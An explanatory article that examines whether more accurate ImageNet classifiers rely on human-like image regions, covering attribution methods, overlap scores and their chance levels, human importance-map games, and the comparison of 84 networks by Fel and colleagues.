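# Does higher ImageNet accuracy imply that vision models use human-like features? Evidence from attribution maps

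## What would it mean for a vision model to use human-like features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from labeled photographs. Training adjusts a network's internal weights to make the correct label for each photograph more probable. Researchers have mostly judged these networks by their accuracy on a collection of photographs named ImageNet, which has risen steeply. But accuracy doesn't show which part of a photograph produced the answer. A network could correctly label a picture "speedboat" because of the hull or because of the water around it, whereas people rely mostly on the boat. It is hard to settle whether networks have become more like people in this respect as their accuracy has risen, partly because "human-like" covers several different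 claims.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The full ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million images, sorted under headings from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most published results use a subset, ImageNet-1k, which comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had crowd workers check them against 1,000 categories, several of which are kinds of boat. Each photograph has one correct label, even when it shows more than one thing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the model's best guess is that label, and random guessing would score 0.1%.

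*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) started the modern run of results with AlexNet, a convolutional network (CNN) trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The basic part of a CNN is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and responds strongly wherever the pixels underneath match a local pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle. The next layer applies its own filters to those responses, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as a curve and then perhaps the bow of a boat. Because the same filter operates at every position, a boat on the left of the picture sets off much the same responses as a boat on the right.

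For eight years the leading networks were variations on this design. VGG (2014) stacked more layers of small filters. ResNet (2015) introduced connections that add a layer's input to its output, which made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. DenseNet (2016) gave each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. EfficientNet (2019) increased depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions.

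The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, replaced the sliding filter with attention. It cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Attention then updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from the other patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. A patch of hull can use information from a patch of distant shoreline in the first layer, whereas far-apart regions in a CNN usually interact only after several layers. Swin (2021) confined attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. ConvNeXt (2022) returned to convolutions and borrowed several design choices from transformers.

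The figures below come from the AlexNet paper and two public leaderboards, Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* and OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*. AlexNet's figure is for the 2010 competition's test images, so the gap between it and the others is approximate.

| Model | Year | Type | Top-1 accuracy | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | CNN | 60.3% | Krizhevsky and colleagues |
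| ResNet-50 | 2015 | CNN | 76.15% | Codesota |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | CNN | 77.1% | Codesota |
| ViT-H/14 | 2020 | Transformer | 88.55% | OpenCodePapers |
| Swin-L | 2021 | Transformer | 87.3% | OpenCodePapers |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2022 | CNN | 87.8% | OpenCodePapers |
| CoCa | 2022 | Transformer, trained on images with text | 91.0% | OpenCodePapers |

Architecture explains only part of this rise. Most of the later models are much larger, and several used extra training images. ConvNeXt-XL, for instance, was first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest of its family. The much larger EfficientNet-L2 reaches 90.2% on the OpenCodePapers list, above the ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models in the table, because of its size and a training method in which a second network labels unlabelled images. Comparing CNNs with transformers usually means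 comparing training data and model size as well.

The record has barely moved since 2022. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports 91.1% for BASIC-L, another image-and-text model, trained with a different rule for updating its weights. The highest claim appears to be 92.4%, from *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023), which describes a network that learns from pictures, video, sound, text and 3D data together. That self-reported figure deserves some caution because neither leaderboard credits OmniVec with the record, and OpenCodePapers lists its successor, OmniVec2, at only 89.3%. The OmniVec paper also gives different values in its text and tables for two of its other scores. About 91% is the safer figure for the state of the art.

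The labels may partly explain the plateau. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) cites an error rate of about 20% in the labels of the validation set, the images on which researchers usually report accuracy, and estimates that 15–21% of those images contain objects of several classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) also reports overlapping class definitions and duplicate images. If the 20% figure is right, a classifier that always gave the true answer would score around 80%. A model that scores 91% must then match many wrong labels, presumably because it has learned regularities in how the dataset's makers collected and labelled the images. Further gains at the highest accuracies are therefore doubtful evidence of better recognition, let alone of more human-like recognition.

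### What an attribution map is

An attribution map is an attempt to show what a model based its decision on, which accuracy does not measure. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, calls the methods that produce these maps saliency methods and defines them as ways of estimating how important each input feature, such as a pixel, was to the model's decision. One can display the estimates as a second image of the same size, bright where the estimated importance is high.

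The simplest kind, the vanilla gradient, rests on a derivative. The network computes a score for "speedboat" from all the pixel values. For each pixel, one asks how fast that score would change if the pixel's value changed very slightly:

importance of pixel *p* = |∂(speedboat score) / ∂*p*|

If small changes to the hull move the score a lot and small changes to the water hardly move it, the map is bright on the hull. Grad-CAM, the other common kind, weights the feature maps of a late layer in the network by their gradients and adds them up. This gives a coarser map, with a blob over the hull instead of scattered dots.

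Both are estimates. A derivative measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of removing the water altogether. Researchers also choose a method partly for convenience. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used gradients because they needed a method that would run on 84 different networks without special settings for each.

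### Same places, same properties, same combination

Fel and colleagues divide human recognition into finding where the important features are and integrating them into a decision. It also helps to distinguish where observers attend from what they pick up there, because two observers can attend to the same spot and pick up different information.

The claim about *location* is that the model relies on the same places in the image as people do. For the speedboat, that means the hull and not the water.

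The claim about *properties* is that the model uses the same kind of information as people do at those places. A speedboat has an outline, a surface texture such as glossy fibreglass, and parts such as a windscreen and an outboard motor. A person can recognise a speedboat from a line drawing, which has no gloss or colour. A network that depends on the gloss would fail on the drawing, even though it relied on the right region of the photograph.

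The claim about *combination* is that the model puts the pieces together as people do. In the photograph, the boat's windscreen sits on top of the hull and the motor hangs at the stern. If the photograph were cut into squares and shuffled, a person would notice that the parts were in the wrong places, but some networks could not detect the difference. BagNet33 classifies patches of the image 33 pixels across and averages their evidence without regard to where each patch came from. It still reaches 63% top-1 accuracy, according to Fel and colleagues, which is about AlexNet's level. A model can therefore score respectably on ImageNet without any information about how the large parts of an object fit together.

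Attribution maps give direct evidence about location, at least to the extent that they are faithful to the network, but very little about properties and combination. A map holds one number per pixel or patch, so a highlighted hull looks the same whether the network used its outline or its gloss. The map also doesn't show whether the windscreen counted only because there was a hull beneath it. To learn about properties and combination, a researcher has to change the picture and see how the answer changes. Fel and colleagues did this with 199 people, who had to say within about half a second whether a picture showed an animal. The experimenters revealed between 1% and 100% of the picture's important pixels against a scrambled background. The improvement in performance as more pixels appear gives some evidence of how an observer uses them, and researchers can test a network on the same partial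 pictures.

### Why accuracy seemed likely to bring alignment

There was some evidence for the hope that better classifiers would also be more human-like. People wrote the labels, and the obvious way to reproduce their judgements across 1,000 categories is to use the features they used. Experiments on transfer, meaning the reuse of a trained network for a new task, also supported this hope. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 CNNs with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other image collections, including food, birds, aircraft, textures and scenes. When they froze each network and fitted only a linear classifier to the outputs of its next-to-last layer, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average performance on the new collections was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new task, the correlation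 was 0.96. The more accurate networks seemed to have learned more about what things look like.

But those 16 networks were all trained with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used versions published by other laboratories, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices that altered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Transfer performance differed about as much between the default and best settings as between the worst and best networks. Two networks with nearly equal top-1 accuracy can evidently contain quite different features. Good transfer would also not prove that a network uses human-like features. A network that recognizes boats by the water around them could transfer well, because boats in other photograph collections also tend to be on water.

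Neuroscience once offered another reason for optimism. Fel and colleagues recount that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy at first seemed to better explain the activity that objects evoke in the visual system. More recent large networks explain this activity worse than older, less accurate ones.

### Shortcut features

Training rewards only the correct label, so a model can use any property of the photographs that correlates with the label, even if that property isn't part of what makes the object a boat. Such properties are called shortcut features. Speedboats are usually photographed on water, so water predicts "speedboat". Water alone cannot distinguish a speedboat from a canoe, but it narrows 1,000 candidates to a small group, and other scenery can narrow them further. A long white wake suggests a speedboat, for example, and a canal between old houses suggests a gondola. Texture can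 also be a shortcut. A network that depends on the gloss of the hull uses the right part of the image but not the feature a human would use, and an attribution map will not reveal the difference.

The organisers of the ImageNet competition considered this problem early on. Russakovsky and colleagues report that in 2011 the organisers introduced a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object itself and not its surroundings. They dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because there was no sensible way to draw a box around them. Top-1 accuracy, which became the field's standard measure, doesn't require a box.

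Bang and colleagues trained two networks on small images of handwritten digits, white on black, with a coloured square in the top-left corner. For one network, the colour matched the digit during training (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), which gave it a known shortcut. For the other, the colours were random. On test images with matching colours, the network with the shortcut scored 99.6% and the other 98.1%, so choosing by accuracy alone would pick the wrong network. When the colours were randomised, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, while the second's stayed at 98.1%. Vanilla gradients distinguished the two without randomising the colours. The most important pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of images for the network with the shortcut, compared with 69.9% for the other.

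The sound network's top pixel fell on the digit in 69.9% of images and almost never in the coloured square, so in roughly three images out of ten it must have fallen on plain black background. This isn't necessarily an error. The black gap on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, so a pixel there can matter a great deal to the score. A map that highlights pixels off the object is still a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

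People also use context. They can tell that a white speck far out on a lake is probably a boat because they see the lake. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues found a difference of degree, with people picking out less of the context and more of the object's parts than the networks relied on.

### The labelled object and the regions people find important

To measure whether a model uses human-like features, researchers compare its attribution map with one of two standards. The first is the object region, which is marked by a bounding box around the labelled object or by a mask that follows its outline pixel by pixel. ImageNet comes with boxes, and Bang and colleagues treat them as the human explanation for an ImageNet label. The second is a human importance map, which researchers make by asking people to pick out the parts of a picture that help them recognise the object, for example by clicking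 on them in an online game.

The regions people mark as important differ from the box drawn around an object. Fel and colleagues found that people mostly marked parts of the face on animals. On other objects, they favoured the part that makes the thing usable, such as the spade of a shovel. They left much of a dog and most of a shovel's handle unmarked, though a box would contain both. A box also includes some background, such as the water along a speedboat's hull and the sky beside its windscreen, so a network that relies on the water close to the boat gets partial credit. A pixel mask removes that credit because it excludes the background. Neither a box nor a mask covers a second object elsewhere in the picture, even if a person would think it equally worth naming.

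Whether a model appears to use human-like features can depend on the standard chosen. A network that recognises dogs by their tails uses only the labelled object, so it agrees perfectly with the bounding box but not at all with a human map that marks only the face.

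## How is the overlap between attribution maps and object regions scored?

Researchers usually use a single number, such as an average overlap of 0.2, to report how much a network relies on the labelled object. Computing it takes several steps, and research groups make different choices at nearly all of them, so a score of 0.4 can mean near-perfect agreement under one procedure and chance-level agreement under another.

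### From the photograph to the map

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods usually explain the raw score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this too. The probability would work poorly because, when a network is almost certain of "speedboat", small changes to any pixel hardly affect it, so a map of its derivatives would be nearly blank. The probability of "speedboat" also rises when the evidence for "canoe" falls, so the map would mix evidence about the two classes.

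The researcher also has to choose which class the map explains. Arras and colleagues use the class the model predicts. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) uses the labelled class, even if the model predicts another. If a model mistakes a speedboat for a canoe, the first approach explains "canoe" and the second explains "speedboat". The two maps may still look alike because, as Arras and colleagues point out, a classifier detects all the important features in an image before its last layer weighs them for each class.

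If *f* is the raw speedboat score and xᵢ is a single input value (the red, green or blue intensity at one position), the vanilla gradient is the derivative Rᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network computes it for all input values at once. The method's weakness is that it can miss important pixels when the score saturates. For example, if the score rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays flat, the derivative at a brightness of 2 is zero. The map then shows the pixel as irrelevant, even though the score would fall if the pixel went dark.

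Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up derivatives along a path from a baseline image *b* to the photograph *x*:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes the baseline as typically a black image. One fades the photograph in from black in small steps, computes the gradient for each pixel at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in the pixel. In the example above, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the pixel raised the score. Over the whole image, the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline. Where the photograph is black, xᵢ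 − bᵢ is zero, so a black outboard motor gets no attribution however much the network depends on it.

The feature maps that Grad-CAM weights usually come from the last convolutional layer. Call them A₁, A₂ and so on, each a grid of *h* × *w* cells. The weight αₖ is the average derivative of the score over one grid, and negative totals become zero:

αₖ = (1 / hw) × Σ ∂f / ∂Aₖ(u, v), summed over all cells (u, v)

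map(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

The grid is often only 7 cells across, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, and the program interpolates between cells to make a full-size map. A vision transformer has no convolutional layer at the end, so Cedro and Chlebus take the outputs of a normalisation layer in the last block and arrange the patches back into a grid. Grad-CAM sometimes returns a map of all zeros, as Arras and colleagues found for some of their images. Anyone averaging the scores has to decide whether to drop such images or count them as failures.

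### Colour channels and thresholds

The vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients give three values per position, one for each colour channel, while an object region has only one. The three values therefore have to be combined, and the result depends on how. If the derivatives at a pixel are +0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue, their sum is 0 and the pixel seems irrelevant, but the largest absolute value is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value and found that taking the mean made their results worse. Bang and colleagues scaled importance to between 0 and 1 and summed over the channels. Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature, so they tried ten ways of combining the values and reported whichever worked best for each attribution method and score. Grad-CAM doesn't need this step because it already gives one non-negative value per position.

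Some scores also require a threshold to separate important pixels from unimportant ones. For vanilla gradients, Bang and colleagues kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the map's mean importance, because a threshold at the mean gave broad, unfocused maps and one at two standard deviations above it left too few pixels. For Grad-CAM, they used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to draw a box around the object, tuned the threshold separately for each method on held-out images. The best threshold was five times the map's mean for gradients and the mean itself for class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

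A threshold at one standard deviation above the mean largely determines how much of the image the map highlights. If the importance values followed a bell curve, about 16% of pixels would pass. No more than half can pass under any distribution. This limits the scores a network can get, regardless of what it relies on.

### Four scores for object regions

Let *H* be the set of pixels in the object region (a box or a mask). Let *S* be the set of pixels that the map highlights after thresholding. Let R(p) be the pooled, non-negative importance of pixel *p*.

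Intersection-over-union, or IoU, divides the area that the two sets share by the area that they cover together:

IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

The intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0, when the sets don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) combined scores of this kind with whether the prediction was correct, and sorted individual decisions into eight patterns of model behaviour. Bang and colleagues adopted the IoU and averaged it over a whole dataset to score the network.

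The pointing game, from Zhang and colleagues, needs no threshold. It takes only the pixel with the highest importance:

pointing game = 1 if the top pixel lies in *H*, otherwise 0

Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. Zhang and colleagues also counted misses within 15 pixels of the object as hits, to avoid penalising coarse maps.

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores that use more of the map than its top pixel but still don't need a threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls inside the region:

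mass accuracy = Σ R(p) over pixels in *H* / Σ R(p) over all pixels

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the region contains *K* pixels, one takes the *K* most important pixels of the map and counts how many lie in the region:

rank accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ H| / K

These two scores were meant to compare attribution methods. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network that answered questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The surface contains no information about the answer, so importance that falls on it probably reflects a fault in the attribution method. In a photograph of a speedboat, however, the network may rely on the water, so importance there may be correct. Arras and colleagues therefore consider object localisation an unreliable test of attribution methods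 on ImageNet-style photographs. Studies that score networks instead assume that the map is faithful and take importance outside the object as evidence of what the network relies on.

### What an uninformative map would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a map unrelated to the image would get. Suppose the object region covers a share *a* of the picture, and the map is random noise that is equally likely to be high at any position. The top pixel then lands in the region with probability *a*, which is the chance level of the pointing game. Mass accuracy and rank accuracy have the same chance level, because on average the region receives a share *a* of the total importance and contains a share *a* of the *K* top-ranked pixels.

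For the IoU, the share *s* of the picture that the map highlights matters as well. A random set of this size overlaps the region in about *as* of the picture. The union is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap, so

chance IoU ≈ as / (a + s − as)

If a speedboat's region covers 40% of a photograph and a map highlights 15% of the photograph, the overlap expected by chance is 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06. The union is then 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.49, so the chance IoU is about 0.12. The highest possible IoU is only 0.375, which occurs when the map lies wholly inside the region, giving an overlap of 0.15 and a union of 0.40. Even an IoU of 0.20 means that 61% of the highlighted pixels are on the object, compared with 40% by chance.

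The table gives the scores of four maps for this photograph. Highlighted pixels all have the same importance, other pixels have none, and ties are broken at random.

| Map | Pointing game | IoU | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the object region | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% of the picture, all inside the region | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 15% of the picture, scattered at random | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
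| The whole picture, evenly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A map that highlights the whole picture can have a higher IoU than a map that lies entirely on the object. Thresholding at one standard deviation above the mean prevents this because it never selects the whole picture, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 doesn't prevent it. A diffuse Grad-CAM map can score higher simply because it covers a larger area. Bang and colleagues obtained IoU scores of roughly 0 to 0.2 with vanilla gradients and 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, and some of that gap could come from how much of the picture each method highlights.

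Object size also affects the scores. If the speedboat filled 80% of the frame and the map still highlighted 15%, the chance IoU would rise to 0.14 and the maximum possible IoU would fall to 0.19. Nearly all networks would then have similar IoU scores, whatever they relied on. Large objects also make the pointing game easier. Zhang and colleagues called it trivial for images with one large dominant object, and they reported separate results for harder images, in which the target category covered less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category was present.

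The 15-pixel tolerance raises the chance level further. In a 224×224-pixel image, a 100×100-pixel box covers 20% of the area, or 34% with a 15-pixel margin on every side. Also, *a* is the correct chance level only for maps with no positional bias. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one of the two photograph collections that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Parts, boxes and backgrounds

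A person can recognise a speedboat from its bow and windscreen, and a network that relies on just these parts is hardly less human-like than one that relies on the whole boat. It gets full scores on the pointing game and mass accuracy. Its IoU is lower because IoU compares the map with the whole boat, and its rank accuracy also falls when the map assigns zero attribution to the rest of the boat. The rank accuracy of 0.56 in the table comes from the 15% of the picture that the map correctly highlights, plus some pixels tied at zero that happen to fall on the boat.

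Zhang and colleagues found this difference with their own attribution method, which passes the class signal backwards through the positive weights of the network. A contrastive version subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, and usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. With GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on one photograph collection, and the plain version scored 79.3%. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%. Which version is better depends on whether one wants a distinctive part or a whole outline. The choice between the IoU and the pointing game seems to matter less for ranking networks with a single attribution method, since Bang and colleagues found a rank correlation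 of 0.90 between the two scores across their ImageNet models.

The pointing game has the opposite weakness, because it considers only the most important pixel. Nearly all the importance in a map could lie on the water, and the map would still score a hit if its highest value fell on the hull. Mass accuracy would reveal this, but it is sensitive to noise, since many faint values scattered over a large background can add up to more than a few strong ones on a small object. Rank accuracy avoids that problem by ignoring magnitudes, but it then counts every pixel in the top *K* equally.

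People's judgments of overlap don't quite match IoU either. A map that covers half the object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a map that covers the whole object and an equal area outside it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with the object. Participants accepted maps that extended beyond the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it.

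Scoring against a box can give a map a lot of credit for highlighting background. Suppose the speedboat's own pixels cover 25% of the photograph and its box covers 40%, with water and sky in the corners making up the other 15%. A map that highlights exactly those corners is entirely inside the box, so it scores 1 in the pointing game, 1 for mass accuracy and 0.375 for IoU, the same as a map of equal size on the hull. Against a pixel mask, it would score 0 on all three. Bang and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's large boxes had helped one small network score higher even though its maps were less focused.

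### Positive and negative attributions

Pooling by absolute value discards the sign of the attributions. Cedro and Chlebus object that this counts evidence against a class as though it were evidence for it. Their alternative, Dual-Polarity Precision, keeps positive and negative attributions apart:

P₊ = positive attribution inside the region / all positive attribution

P₋ = negative attribution outside the region / all negative attribution

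Dual-Polarity Precision = (P₊ + P₋) / 2

A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The score is high when evidence for the class lies on the object and evidence against the class lies elsewhere.

For a random map with both signs, the expected share of positive attribution inside the region is *a*, and the expected share of negative attribution outside it is 1 − *a*. Their average is (a + 1 − a) / 2 = 0.5, regardless of the object's size. Cedro and Chlebus give the same baseline.

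Grad-CAM has no negative values, so P₋ is zero and the score can't exceed 0.5. A uniform positive map has P₊ = *a* and therefore scores *a*/2, but Cedro and Chlebus give a baseline of 0 for maps without negative values. Such a map scores 0 only if it avoids the object entirely, which is much worse than chance. The baseline can be checked against their results for 11 networks, which they tested on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays, with masks around the animal or the diseased area.

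| Images | Average share of the image inside the mask | Chance level, a/2 | Grad-CAM scores of the 11 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.15 | 0.155–0.225 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.09 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4% | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

The best network scored 0.225 on pets, which means that 45% of the importance fell on an animal covering about 30% of the image. The lowest score, 0.155, is close to what a blank map would get. Cedro and Chlebus describe the pet scores as clearly above the baseline, but this does not hold for every network. The comparison is slightly rough because the average mask size comes from the full datasets and the scores come from a sample of images.

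The signed version has a deeper problem, which is that it gives the chance score of 0.5 whenever the same share of positive and negative attribution falls on the object, however large that share is. For example, if all the attribution lies on the speedboat, half of it positive and half negative, P₊ is 1 and P₋ is 0, so the score is 0.5. This seems to have happened with the COVID-19 X-rays. For vanilla gradients, rank accuracy was between 0.247 and 0.296, well above a chance level of about 0.18, but Dual-Polarity Precision stayed between 0.495 and 0.500.

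We should expect a gradient to have mixed signs on the object, because its sign only shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. If a dark hull against pale water is good evidence for a speedboat, brightening the hull may lower the score, so the gradient there is negative even though the hull supports the answer. The sign is a better guide to support or opposition in Integrated Gradients, which measures each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline. Even then, a network can rely on the boat where the attribution is negative. For example, a flat stern that looks a bit like a canoe's might count against "speedboat", but the network would still be using the object. Counting magnitudes and ignoring signs is therefore more useful for finding where a network gets its information.

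### Comparison with a human importance map

A human importance map grades every pixel by how often people picked it out, so there is no need to reduce it to a region. Fel and colleagues compare it with the vanilla gradient by Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the pixels from least to most important in each map and correlate the two sets of ranks:

ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of the model's ranks × standard deviation of the human ranks)

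A value of 1 means that the two maps put all pixels in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Random noise scores 0 on average, regardless of object size. A uniform map has no score because its ranks don't vary, so the formula divides by zero. Zero is too low a baseline for a map that merely favours the middle of the picture, because people also tend to click there.

People don't agree perfectly among themselves, and Fel and colleagues correct for this. They split the participants at random into two halves, correlated the importance maps of the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was 0.66. They then divided each network's score by this number:

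alignment score = ρ / 0.66

A raw correlation of 0.33 thus becomes 50%. A network compared with the map from the full group could in principle score above 100%, because a map from half the participants is noisier than one from all of them. The score is therefore not a percentage of the best possible result. The division doesn't change the ranking of networks, since every correlation is divided by the same number.

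### Averaging over images

The last step is an average over *N* images:

score of the network = (1 / N) × Σ score of image *i*

Bang and colleagues average over all images, while Zhang and colleagues compute the accuracy for each object category and then average over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. An average IoU of 0.2 could mean that every image scored 0.2, or that half scored 0.4 and the other half 0. The second pattern would suggest that the network relies on the object in some images and on the background in others.

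Chance levels need the same averaging across images. For the pointing game, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, the chance level is just the average region size, but putting that average into the chance formula for the IoU gives a figure that is too high. For example, if half the objects cover 10% of the picture and half cover 70%, the average is 40%, and with 15% of each picture highlighted the formula gives 0.12. Calculating the chance level for each image and then averaging gives 0.10.

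## Do more accurate models rely on the regions people find important?

More accurate models rely more on the regions people find important only up to a point, according to the largest comparison so far. Agreement between networks' gradient maps and human importance maps was highest at moderate top-1 accuracy. The most accurate network's maps matched the human maps no better than those of a network that misclassified 37% of its test images. The human maps came from two online games built by a Brown University laboratory that has also done most of the later work on this question.

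### Two games for collecting human importance maps

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes the first game, Clicktionary. It paired people online as a "teacher", who saw a photograph, and a "student", who saw a blank canvas. When the teacher dragged the mouse across the photograph, small squares of it appeared on the student's canvas, each 18 pixels wide in an image 300 pixels wide. The student typed guesses until one was right. Teams competed to use the fewest squares, which encouraged teachers to start with the most informative part of the object. The program placed each square next to the previous one, because scattered squares might have let a teacher sketch the object's shape. Each photograph's importance map is the average of the squares over all pairs of players.

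Sixty people played the game, 46 in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Together they covered 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 categories. Linsley and colleagues randomly split the players into halves and correlated the two halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second.

Collecting more maps was hard because two players had to be online at the same time. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network and named the new game ClickMe. The player saw a photograph with its category written above it and painted the parts most informative for recognising that category. The network, a VGG16, received only those parts. A round ended when the correct category was among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Over eight months, 1,235 players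 produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs.

That is an average of only 2.4 maps per photograph, so individual ClickMe maps are less reliable than Clicktionary's. After blurring, two players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58. When the two players' photographs were unrelated, the correlation was still 0.18, presumably because objects tend to be near the middle and players click there. Centre bias could therefore account for nearly a third of the apparent agreement between people.

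Players might also have learned what helps a neural network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues checked this with the 200 most frequent players. Their network partner recognised 53.6% of the images in both the first and second halves of their rounds, so they hadn't improved at helping it. For ten photographs that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a correlation of 0.59.

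Linsley and colleagues tested whether the marked regions are enough for recognition by briefly showing 120 people partly hidden photographs and asking whether each contained an animal. When ClickMe maps determined which parts were visible, people reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels. Other participants, who saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, needed the whole photograph to reach their best accuracy.

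The maps are less informative about the parts that players left blank. A round stops once the partner has recognised the object, so a useful part may stay blank because another part was enough. A network that relies on the blank part then gets a low score.

### Accuracy and alignment across 84 networks

Fel and colleagues compared these human maps with the vanilla gradients of 84 published networks. They list 50 CNNs trained only on ImageNet, 6 CNNs trained on additional data, 6 CNNs trained on unlabeled photographs, 10 vision transformers, and 13 networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. These counts add up to 85, not 84, so one of the numbers must be slightly off.

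DenseNet121, a CNN from 2016, had the highest alignment score at 38%, which is a raw rank correlation of about 0.25 divided by the human agreement of 0.66. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network in the study, with 85.8% top-1 accuracy, but its alignment was only 22%. BagNet33, which ignores how patches fit together, also scored 22%, with 63% accuracy.

Fel and colleagues describe the falling part of the curve as a trade-off and draw it as a Pareto frontier, a line through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. A network can be on this line only if every more accurate network is less aligned, so the line would slope downwards even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated, unless the most accurate network was also the most aligned. The frontier shows that the best available alignment drops from 38% to 22% as accuracy increases, but it doesn't show that a typical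 network loses alignment as it gains accuracy.

The comparison between ConvNeXt and BagNet33 avoids this problem. Their accuracies differ by almost 23 percentage points, but their alignment scores are the same. This is enough to show that higher accuracy doesn't always bring more human-like gradient maps, whether or not there is also a trade-off between accuracy and alignment.

Fel and colleagues also tested how much of the alignment could come from centre bias. They averaged the ClickMe maps into a single blob near the middle of the frame and used it as the prediction for every photograph, regardless of its content. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this blob. The others may still rely on the object to some extent, because random noise would score about zero, so a network can do worse than the blob and still be well above chance. The blob also benefits from being smooth, like the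 human maps, whereas gradients are speckled.

It's unclear which photographs the ClickMe scores are based on. Fel and colleagues write that they used ClickMe maps of images from ImageNet's validation set, but according to Linsley and colleagues, who collected the maps, ClickMe didn't include that set. If the photographs came from the training set, most of the networks were trained on them with their labels, and the networks' gradients on these photographs might differ from those on new images.

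### Clicktionary and the timed experiment

Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 200 Clicktionary photographs and again found that alignment worsened as accuracy improved. This makes it less likely that the result comes from the thin ClickMe data or from using a network as a partner. Across networks, the correlation between the ClickMe and Clicktionary scores was 0.77. But both comparisons used the same kind of gradient map, so any fault in that method would affect both.

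The timed experiment doesn't require an attribution map of the network. In it, 199 people decided whether partly hidden pictures showed an animal. Fel and colleagues made the pictures from the Clicktionary photographs by removing the colour and revealing the pixels that people had marked as most important. They showed the same pictures to the networks and counted a network's answer as "animal" if the highest-scoring of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal.

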